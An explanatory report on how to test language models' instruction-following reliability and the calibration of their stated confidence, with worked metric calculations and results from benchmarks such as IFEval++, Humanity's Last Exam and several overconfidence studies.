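Testing a model once on each prompt can make it look more dependable than it is. The model may pass because of a lucky choice of tokens or a convenient wording, then fail when another user asks for nearly the same thing. Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ to measure this. They kept the 541 original prompts and added nine variants of each: three rephrased it, three added a harmless extra instruction, and three changed a detail such as the number of words. A model got credit for a group of ten prompts only if it passed them all.

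GPT-5, the best of the 46 models, passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the groups. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the largest relative drop, from 58.0% to 22.2%. The drop also varied by type of rule. Across six leading models, the average success rate fell from 99.1% to 96.0% for adding a title and from 79.7% to 38.7% for writing entirely in capital letters.

Part of any such drop occurs because passing ten variants is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had passed every variant 95.9% of the time, with independent failures, it would have passed only about 66% of the groups. It actually passed 78.4%, so its failures were concentrated in certain groups. Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times, unchanged, on another model, Llama 3.3 70B. It passed 92.1% of prompts on one try, 85.6% on all ten repetitions and 71.0% on all ten variants, so changing the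 prompt exposed failures that repeating it did not.

Two small models also had to predict which prompts they would fail, by rating their chance of success from 0 to 9 before trying each one. When a prompt the model went on to follow was compared with one it went on to fail, one model had given the first a higher rating only 55% of the time and the other only 52%, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity reached about 76%.

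*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used both repetitions and variants to test current models. It has 544 questions about text and images, in 136 groups of four similar questions. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers calculated the probability that four tries at a question would all be right, then multiplied the results for the four questions in each group. A model that is right on five of six tries at a question has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its score for four tries is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six tries leave out the wrong one.

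The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When all 16 tries in a group had to be right, they averaged 86%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. The ideal stated confidence is close to 0% for the first kind and somewhere between 0% and 100% for the second. An evaluator needs repeated tries to tell the two kinds apart.

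These stricter scores are a poor match for confidence in a single reply. A model that states 95% confidence in each reply and is right 95% of the time is not overconfident, even if it gets every reply right in only 80% of the groups. To measure overconfidence about consistency, the evaluator would have to ask the model how likely it is to succeed on every variant and every try.

### New tasks, and enough of them

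Zhou and colleagues published the IFEval prompts and checking programs in 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training. Developers also train models on the same kinds of rule. For example, Yoon and colleagues describe a public training set of 95,373 prompts that draws on IFEval's instructions. Such training can raise scores. When Dong and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on close relatives of the IFEval prompts, the share of groups it passed rose from about 35% to over 45%. Training on general instructions slightly lowered that share.

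The easiest way to get new tasks is to change the settings in existing ones, such as word limits. Dong and colleagues varied the word limits in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, and found that a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make a model fail many of them. New kinds of rule are a harder test. IFBench, a successor to IFEval, has 58 kinds of instruction chosen to differ from those models usually train on, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a list of tests the company runs.

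A model may also have memorised the answer to a logic puzzle. In 8% of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had overlooked a changed detail and either solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. They keep 432 of their 544 questions private to stop future models from learning them.

The test should also include rules that go against a model's habits, such as an instruction to give advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks. In *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding agents with 256 marked rules, all 12 leading models did worse on rules of this type.

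Using more tasks makes the accuracy figure more precise. For *n* unrelated tasks and an accuracy of *p*, the margin of error is roughly 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 60% accuracy, the margin is about 10 percentage points with 100 tasks and 4 with 500. Harada and colleagues found that about 500 samples were enough to estimate how a model's accuracy falls as instructions are added.

Variants of the same prompt provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Kutomanov cites work by Miller showing that the true margin of error can be up to three times as large when questions are related, and an evaluator would need nine times as many questions to compensate. Accurate models also need larger tests. A model that is right 98% of the time makes only ten mistakes in 500 tasks, which is too few to show whether its stated confidence is lower when it is wrong.

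Choosing tasks because the model fails them lowers accuracy and can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident, so evaluators should also avoid this. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so their scores are probably lower than they would be on everyday requests.

### What current models score

The best current models follow simple written rules very reliably when they have time to reason. The table gives results from Kelly and colleagues for the five highest-scoring models they tested and for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best model in the test. The last two columns cover 40 groups of questions on arithmetic, sorting, editing text and similar tasks. Thirteen of these groups test whether a model follows strict instructions about what a reply must contain or avoid. "Low effort" is a setting that limits how much the model reasons before it answers.

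| Model | All questions, single try | All questions, all 16 tries | Rules and arithmetic, all 16 tries | Same, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 57.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

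Most of the remaining errors had little to do with rules. Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image, such as miscounting objects. People answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time. Refusals count as failures, which lowers the scores of some of Anthropic's models by a few points.

Scores are lower on unfamiliar or more complex instructions. On IFBench, the top score reported by Ai2, the research institute that created it, is 82.9%, from xAI's Grok 4.20 (earlier in 2026). On AdvancedIF, where experts wrote the dialogues and a reply must meet up to 20 criteria, Kutomanov reports 77.9% for GPT-5 (2025).

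High accuracy also limits how overconfident a model can be. If a model is right 98% of the time, its average overconfidence can't exceed two percentage points, even if it states 100% confidence in every reply. A gap of 30 points is possible only if accuracy is 70% or lower. For the best current models, accuracy that low suggests a task with many rules, unfamiliar rules or little time to reason. A report of a large gap should therefore specify the model, its effort setting and the number of rules in each prompt.

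## How to compute the gap

Once every answer has a stated confidence and a mark, an evaluator can calculate the gap in a spreadsheet. Suppose a model answers 100 rule-following tasks, a program marks the answers, and the model uses only three confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70 | 35 | 50% | 45 points |
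| 90% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 50 points |
| 60% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 40 points |
| All | 100 | 45 | 45% | 45.5 points |

These figures are invented, but real models' stated confidence also clusters near the top of the scale. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of answers, *c*ᵢ is the stated confidence in answer *i* as a fraction (0.95 for 95%), and *y*ᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

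### Overconfidence

Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus accuracy:

overconfidence = (Σ*c*ᵢ)/*n* − (Σ*y*ᵢ)/*n*

The mean confidence is (70 × 95% + 20 × 90% + 10 × 60%)/100, or 90.5%. Accuracy is (35 + 8 + 2)/100, or 45%. The gap is 90.5 − 45, or 45.5 percentage points, so the model is overconfident. A negative gap would mean underconfidence.

Overconfidence, the mean stated confidence minus accuracy, is the easiest measure to explain, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, a model might state 95% confidence for half its answers and 55% for the other half, and be right 75% of the time in both halves. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so its overconfidence is zero, although its stated confidence was off by 20 points in each half.

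### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows the gap between stated confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. The horizontal axis is stated confidence and the vertical axis is accuracy, with one point for each group of answers. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

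The example has points at (95, 50), (90, 40) and (60, 20), all far below the diagonal. They rise from left to right, so the model is more accurate when it states higher confidence. From the lowest point to the highest, confidence rises by 35 and accuracy by 30, so the slope is close to the diagonal's.

The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents unless the evaluator writes the count beside it. Here the point at 60% represents ten answers and the point at 95% represents seventy. Michael and colleagues also plot answers at exactly 100% as a separate point, to distinguish claims of absolute certainty from numbers such as 95%.

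### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the distances, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

In this formula, *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, and the vertical bars mean absolute value. With one group for each stated number, the example gives 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.40, which is 0.315 + 0.100 + 0.040, or 0.455.

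ECE equals overconfidence here because the model is overconfident in all three groups. Ignoring the sign of the gaps therefore changes nothing, and their weighted average is mean confidence minus accuracy. If the model were underconfident in some groups, ECE would be larger than overconfidence. For example, the model that stated 95% and 55% has an overconfidence of zero and an ECE of 0.20. You can't tell from ECE alone whether confidence was too high or too low, so it is best to report both figures.

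Some researchers square the gaps before averaging them and take the square root at the end. The result is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

RMS calibration error = √(Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × (accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ)²)

In the example, the weighted squares are 0.7 × 0.2025, 0.2 × 0.25 and 0.1 × 0.16. They add up to 0.20775, and the square root is 0.456. This is almost the same as the ECE because the three gaps are similar in size. Squaring raises the result more when a few answers have much larger gaps than the rest. If a model is perfectly calibrated on 90 answers and overconfident by 50 percentage points on the other ten, its ECE is 0.05, but its RMS calibration error is 0.16. For the same groups, RMS calibration error is always at least as high as ECE, which is always at least as high as overconfidence.

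### Brier score

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = Σ(*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²/*n*

| Answers | Squared difference for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 35 right at 95% | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.0875 |
| 35 wrong at 95% | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 31.5875 |
| 8 right at 90% | 0.10² = 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 12 wrong at 90% | 0.90² = 0.81 | 9.72 |
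| 2 right at 60% | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 8 wrong at 60% | 0.60² = 0.36 | 2.88 |

The totals add up to 44.675, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of about 0.447. The 35 wrong answers at 95% confidence account for 71% of the score.

*AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, notes that the Brier score is the sum of the squared RMS calibration error and a term called refinement. To calculate refinement, the evaluator multiplies each group's accuracy by its error rate and takes the weighted average: 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.239. Adding the squared calibration error of 0.208 gives the Brier score of 0.447 again. Refinement is the part that would remain if the model had stated each group's true accuracy. It is small only when the groups' answers are mostly right or mostly wrong.

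A Brier score is easier to interpret when compared with the score for random guessing. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time scores 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses this baseline, and five of its 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% of questions right. A human tester got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% for every answer would have given the tester a score of 0.208, so the tester must have been good at telling which answers were doubtful.

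### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but nobody has to draw the curve to calculate it. The evaluator pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence. Ties count half:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer is higher + half the tied pairs)/all pairs

The example has 45 right answers and 55 wrong ones, so there are 45 × 55 = 2,475 pairs.

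- The 35 right answers at 95% are higher than the 20 wrong answers at 90% or 60%, which makes 700 pairs. The 8 right answers at 90% are higher than the 8 wrong ones at 60%, which makes 64 more, for a total of 764.
- The tied pairs number 35 × 35 at 95%, 8 × 12 at 90% and 2 × 8 at 60%, for a total of 1,337. Half of that is 668.5.

AUROC is therefore (764 + 668.5)/2,475, or about 0.58. If someone picked one right answer and one wrong answer at random and trusted the one with higher confidence, flipping a coin for ties, they would choose the right answer about 58% of the time. With only 100 answers, the margin of error is about 0.09, so we can't quite rule out that the model's confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

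More than half the pairs are tied because 70 answers have the same stated confidence. If the model had made finer distinctions within each confidence level, its AUROC could have been anywhere from 0.31 to 0.85, depending on whether those distinctions were misleading or helpful.

### A perfect score for a useless number

Suppose a second model gives the same 100 answers but states 45% confidence in every one. There is only one group, with a mean confidence of 45% and an accuracy of 45%, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score is 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475, which is much better than the first model's 0.447. But the right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help sort right answers from wrong ones.

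A third model states 90% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong, like the forecaster whose 90% always meant rain.

| Confidence stated for the same 100 answers | Overconfidence | ECE | RMS calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90% or 60%, as in the example | 45.5 points | 0.455 | 0.456 | 0.447 | 0.58 |
| 45% every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.50 |
| 90% if right, 80% if wrong | 39.5 points | 0.485 | 0.597 | 0.357 | 1.00 |

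The third model has the worst ECE and the best AUROC. The Brier score takes some account of discrimination, but the third model's is still worse than that of the model that always states 45%, because the penalty for stating 80% on 55 wrong answers is so large. Reporting only one of these figures can make any of the three models look good or bad. Accuracy, overconfidence and AUROC together give a fair picture, and all three can be calculated without choosing how to group the answers.

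### How much is chance

The model was right on 35 of the 70 answers it gave with 95% confidence, an accuracy of 50%. The margin of error is 2 × √(0.5 × 0.5/70), or about 12 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy at this confidence level is probably between 38% and 62%. That whole range is far below 95%, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

Accuracy estimates are less precise for smaller groups of answers. With two right answers out of ten, the same formula gives an accuracy of 20% plus or minus 25 points, a range that includes impossible negative values. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small groups, runs from 6% to 51%. For overconfidence across all 100 answers, the margin is about 10 points, so the evaluator could report 45.5 points with a range of roughly 36 to 55.

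Chance also pushes ECE upwards. If a model is perfectly calibrated at 60% and gives ten answers at that level, it gets exactly six right only about a quarter of the time. On average, its accuracy in such a group is 12 points above or below 60%. ECE averages absolute differences, so these random differences don't cancel out. With one answer per group, the model that always states 45% would have an ECE of 0.495 instead of zero.

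The same thing happens with the RMS version. For a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time, groups of 40 answers give an RMS calibration error of about 0.08 by chance, and groups of 100 give about 0.05. This chance error hardly matters when the measured error is 0.45, but it can account for most of a measured error of 0.10.

### Rounding and the choice of groups

Models often round their confidence to a multiple of five. When Michael and colleagues asked models to predict a person's age at death and state the chance of being within a given number of years, 91.4% of the numbers from chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models. If a model with a 97% chance of being right rounds this to 95% or 100%, the rounding alone creates a gap of two or three points. This gap is negligible in the worked example, but not for a model that is right 98% of the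 time.

Rounded numbers also tend to fall exactly on the boundaries between groups. Researchers often divide the scale into ten equal ranges and must decide whether 90% belongs with the eighties or the nineties. Michael and colleagues' printed formula puts 90% with the eighties, but their plots group it with the nineties.

Merging the 90% and 95% answers into one group doesn't change the ECE in the worked example because the model is overconfident at both levels. But suppose all 20 answers at 90% had been right. With separate groups, the ECE would be 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.375. With the two levels merged, the underconfidence at 90% would cancel part of the overconfidence at 95%, and the ECE would fall to 0.335. Narrower groups hide fewer of these errors but add noise.

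Equal ranges work poorly for stated confidence because most of them are nearly empty. In the example, only two of the ten would contain any answers. The alternative is to sort the answers by confidence and divide the list into groups of equal size. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared methods of correcting an image classifier's confidence and found that equal-size groups ranked the methods more consistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.37 for equal ranges. There is no agreed group size. *AugMix* uses groups of 100, and *AssertBench* (2025), a test of self-assertion in language models, uses groups of 50.

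Equal-size groups have a different problem when many answers share a stated confidence, because the group an answer falls in can depend on how the software orders ties. With groups of 50, the first group in the example would contain the ten answers at 60%, the 20 at 90% and 20 of the 70 at 95%. The RMS calibration error is 0.455 if half of those last 20 are right and 0.499 if all of them are wrong, even though the full set of answers and stated confidences is the same. When a model uses only a few different numbers, making one group for each number avoids both problems, as long as the evaluator also reports how many answers are in each group.

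### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is the best-known public benchmark that reports calibration error from stated confidence. It has 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, science, the humanities and other subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues prompt the model to write an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, in that order and in one reply. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the answer with the key and copies out the confidence score, or enters 100 if there is none. The benchmark then reports the RMS calibration error as a percentage, using code from *PixMix* (2021), a paper on image classifiers. This code groups the answers adaptively instead of using fixed ranges.

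The table compares some of the original scores from early 2025 with 2026 results from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page. The last column shows the approximate calibration error a model with the same accuracy would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | If it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Early 2025* | | | |
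| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% | 92% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80% | 87% |
| *2026* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |

Much of the large fall in calibration error comes from more accurate answers. The rise in accuracy from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would by itself have cut the calibration error of a model that always claimed certainty from 97% to 54%, and Gemini's actual error, 51%, is not far below that. In August 2025, the most accurate model on an earlier version of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had almost the same calibration error, 50%, with an accuracy of only 25.3%. If that model had always claimed certainty, its error would have been 75%,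 so its stated confidence was considerably more cautious.

Accuracy doesn't determine calibration. The most accurate entry on the current leaderboard has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%, while the second most accurate has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%. The second entry has nearly the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but less than half the calibration error.

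The newest models often have no published calibration error. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Sonnet 5.5 but doesn't give its calibration error. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which puts Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% on the text questions, reports only accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions released in September 2026. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, its average overconfidence there can't exceed about 20 points.

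Two features of the benchmark raise the calibration error. The organisers accepted a question for review only if leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, answered it incorrectly, so those models' accuracy was bound to be close to zero. Treating a missing confidence score as 100% also adds overconfidence whenever the answer is wrong.

Errors in the answer key have the same effect. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 668 questions as published, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points more accurate on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. If the models' stated confidence stayed the same, their measured overconfidence would fall by the same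 amount.

The Center for AI Safety treats miscalibration on this benchmark as a safety measure and includes it among the six tests in its Risk Index, which ranks leading models (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues against using calibration error to measure how often models make things up. A model that answers every question falsely and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right but states 0% has an error of 100%.

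High calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence about a model's confidence on simple rules, mainly because the subject matter differs. A model can't work out the number of tendons from the exam question, whereas a word limit or a ban on commas gives it everything it needs to check its answer. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) applies the same formula to a task closer to rule-following. Models write 398 proofs in theoretical computer science and state their confidence in each one before an external verifier accepts or rejects it. The calculation uses groups of 40, so a group with an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points.

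## What has been measured on rule-based tasks

Few studies compare stated confidence with accuracy on tasks that have an explicit rule. Most of these found that models were overconfident, especially where they made the most mistakes. The clearest cases of confidence above 90% with low accuracy come from models that their developers have since replaced, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. For models from late 2025 and 2026, stated confidence still differs widely from accuracy on logic puzzles and tasks with hidden rules, but on easier tests it is sometimes too low.

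### Obeying instructions about form

*Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can detect when they have broken an instruction. Four small open models from 2023 and 2024 replied to the 541 IFEval prompts and rated from 0 to 9 how likely each reply was to follow the instructions. IFEval's programs then checked whether the replies followed the instructions.

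| Model | Success rate | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 57% | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 0.50 |
| Phi-3 mini | 54% | 0.53 |

With 541 prompts, the margin of error is about 0.05, so none of these results is clearly better than the chance level of 0.5. The models broke instructions in roughly 40% of replies, and their confidence ratings were almost no help in identifying those replies.

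Part of the trouble was that the ratings also reflected how well a reply was written. Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of the solar system that names no planets. "Objects in space around a star" obeys the instruction but is a poor summary, while a clear, informative paragraph that mentions Mars breaks it. Heo and colleagues had GPT-4 score the quality of Llama 2 7B's replies and then compared the model's average ratings:

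| | Well written | Poorly written |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction | 7.53 | 7.00 |
| Broke the instruction | 7.42 | 6.64 |

Llama 2 7B rated well-written replies that broke the instruction higher on average (7.42) than poorly written replies that followed it (7.00). Good writing raised the rating by 0.5 to 0.8 points, while following the instruction raised it by 0.1 to 0.4. The averages have a spread of about half a point, so the order of those two matters less than the general pattern.

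Two other features of IFEval make models hard to compare. First, replies that broke an instruction tended to be longer, so a signal that only reflects length can look informative. Second, Llama 2 13B's failures were usually obvious, while Llama 2 7B had more near misses, which are harder to spot.

Heo and colleagues therefore built a controlled benchmark in which all four models rated the same replies. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote a correct reply, a clearly wrong one and a subtly wrong one, all of similar length, and the researchers kept only well-written replies. One prompt asks for a refinery operator's résumé that includes the words "friends" and "Hanson". The clearly wrong résumé contains neither word, and the subtly wrong one contains only "Hanson". A more realistic version uses five models' actual replies. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models for stated confidence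 and for a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity.

| Replies to tell apart | Stated confidence | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and clearly wrong | 0.64–0.71 | 0.72–0.79 |
| Correct and subtly wrong | 0.52–0.56 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Correct and wrong, written by real models | 0.48–0.53 | 0.61–0.72 |

The models could often distinguish a clear violation from a correct reply, but they failed when the error was a single missing word. The classifier did little better on subtle errors, which suggests that these models had hardly any usable information about them. When the mistakes were clear or came from real models, the classifier detected information that the stated confidence did not reflect.

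Punctuation rules were an exception. The four models obeyed them in only 10% to 24% of IFEval replies, the lowest rates for any type of instruction. Yet their stated confidence distinguished replies that followed these rules from replies that broke them relatively well, especially in the controlled benchmark.

No repeat of this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, so its results should be taken as describing older models. The nearest newer result is the test by Dong and colleagues, in which two small models rated their chances before each attempt and did about as badly. A repeat with today's best models would need harder prompts, because these models rarely break an individual instruction. Vasileva's prompts with eight instructions would produce plenty of failures to study.

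*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) measures a related ability, listing the rules a model has learned. Fine-tuning a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the rules on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Good compliance is therefore poor evidence that a model can describe the rules it follows.

### Logic games and the hard-easy effect

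The logic games in the study by Michael and colleagues supply all the rules, so a missing fact can't explain a wrong answer. In one, six of eight students must give reports over three days. George can report only on Tuesday, neither Olivia nor Robert can take an afternoon, and if Nina reports before Wednesday, Helen and Irving must both report the next day. The model has to pick the one schedule out of five that breaks no condition.

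The researchers tested 11 models and published their analysis plan in advance. For multiple-choice questions, each model wrote up to 100 words of reasoning, chose an answer and gave a probability for every option. The next table shows their published results for four of the question sets, averaged over the 11 models.

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
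| Science exam questions | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| Logic games | 59% | 84% | +25 points |

Accuracy varies by almost 40 points across the four sets, but confidence varies by only about 10. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and on easy questions it turns into underconfidence.

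Because of this effect, any single figure for how overconfident models are depends on the choice of questions, which makes it hard to interpret. The format may also have contributed to the underconfidence here, since a model that has to divide 100% among four or five options will usually assign a little to each.

On the logic games, four models solved nearly everything and the other seven got fewer than half right, so the average accuracy of 58.6% does not represent any of them.

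| Model | Accuracy on logic games | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| o3 | 96.5% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.0% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 88.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 29.1% | 67.4% |

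OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated almost the same confidence, about 81%, but o3 was right more than twice as often. A user who saw only the 81% could not have known whether to trust the answer. The largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 55 points, for Llama 3.1 8B. The two Llama models had low accuracy, and their average stated confidence was just under 90%.

These results rest on only 86 of the 230 logic questions. The researchers dropped every question that any of the 11 models failed to answer in a usable form, so that they could compare all models on the same ones. The margin of error is about 10 points for a model that is right 40% of the time, which is small beside a gap of 50 points. But the 86 questions may be easier than the rest if models were more likely to give unusable replies to hard ones. The researchers also left out 54 replies, across all the sets,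 in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". All 11 models now have successors.

The same study also found confidence above 90% with low accuracy, but on a different task. The researchers showed each model a passage, a question and an answer, told the model that the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They had chosen the answers so that about half were false. Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence averaged 95.7%, although only 52.1% of the answers were correct. o3's averaged 53.8%. Every model was given the same answers, so the difference between the two came entirely from stated confidence.

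### A test with known probabilities

LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, allows the ideal confidence for each question to be calculated, which most tests do not. A typical question says that an American man has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. Official US life tables give the real probability for any guess, and changing the margin to 1, 10 or 20 years makes the task harder or easier without changing its subject. The task is forecasting, not rule-following, but it isolates the hard-easy effect better than the other test sets.

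The models' average confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the real probability did. Confidence rose from 34.2% at a margin of one year to 80.5% at 20 years, while the real probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

Stated confidence tracked the real probability of success much more closely in the five models marketed as reasoning models than in the six chat models. The average correlation between the two was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The reasoning models' average confidence (53.5%) was also close to their average success probability (54.2%), while the chat models stated 66.5% on average and had a success probability of 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3 was the most extreme case, with overconfidence that rose by almost one point for each point of added difficulty, roughly as it would if the model gave the same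 number every time.

Some models had probably memorised the life tables. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, and it detected clear use of specific table values in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. But memory can't account for the whole advantage. Only 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's replies showed such evidence, yet its average confidence of 53.1% was close to its 54.5% chance of success. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only the replies with no sign of memorised values.

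Claude Sonnet 3.7 was well calibrated on LifeEval but overconfident by 39 points on the logic games. A likely reason is that the difficulty of a life-expectancy question is visible in its wording, since a margin of one year is obviously harder than a margin of 20, whereas the wording of a logic game gives no sign that a model has overlooked a condition.

### Rules of inference applied to facts

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) provides the most direct evidence of confidence above 90% with low accuracy on reasoning problems. Sun, Li and colleagues built 10,000 yes-or-no questions by applying simple rules of inference to facts from Wikidata, a public database. One such rule is transitivity: if a town is in a county and the county is in a state, the town is in the state. Questions generated this way are unlikely to appear word for word in a model's training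 data, so the model has to work out the answer.

The last column of the table shows how often each model was right when it stated 100% confidence, estimated from a line the researchers fitted to the results.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Accuracy at 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 80% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 83% |
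| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 65% |

Accuracy doubled from GPT-3.5 to o1, but average stated confidence rose by only one point, so it was useless for choosing between these models. It was more useful within a model, where small differences near the top of the scale can correspond to large differences in accuracy. On the fitted line, GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time when it stated 100% confidence, but only about 54% of the time when it stated 90%. Even so, stated confidence explained at most 8% of the variation in whether an answer was right.

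Sun and colleagues also put 2,000 of the questions to people, each of whom answered ten. The participants were right 66% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o, but their average confidence was only 70%. They gave odds of 50:50 for nearly 35% of their answers. When they claimed to be certain, however, they were right only 81% of the time. The comparison shows that it is possible to answer these questions without being overconfident by 30 points.

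The task only partly tests rule-following, because the questions don't supply the facts. A model may apply transitivity correctly and still fail because it recalls the wrong county. GPT-3.5's 35% is below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, so something about the questions may have misled it systematically. All five models are out of date, and o1, the best of them, is from 2024.

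### Discrimination in formal subjects

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) covers 33 models, including several from 2026. In March and April 2026, the models answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli sorted the questions into six subject groups and calculated an AUROC for each model in each group.

| Subject group | Average AUROC |
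|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

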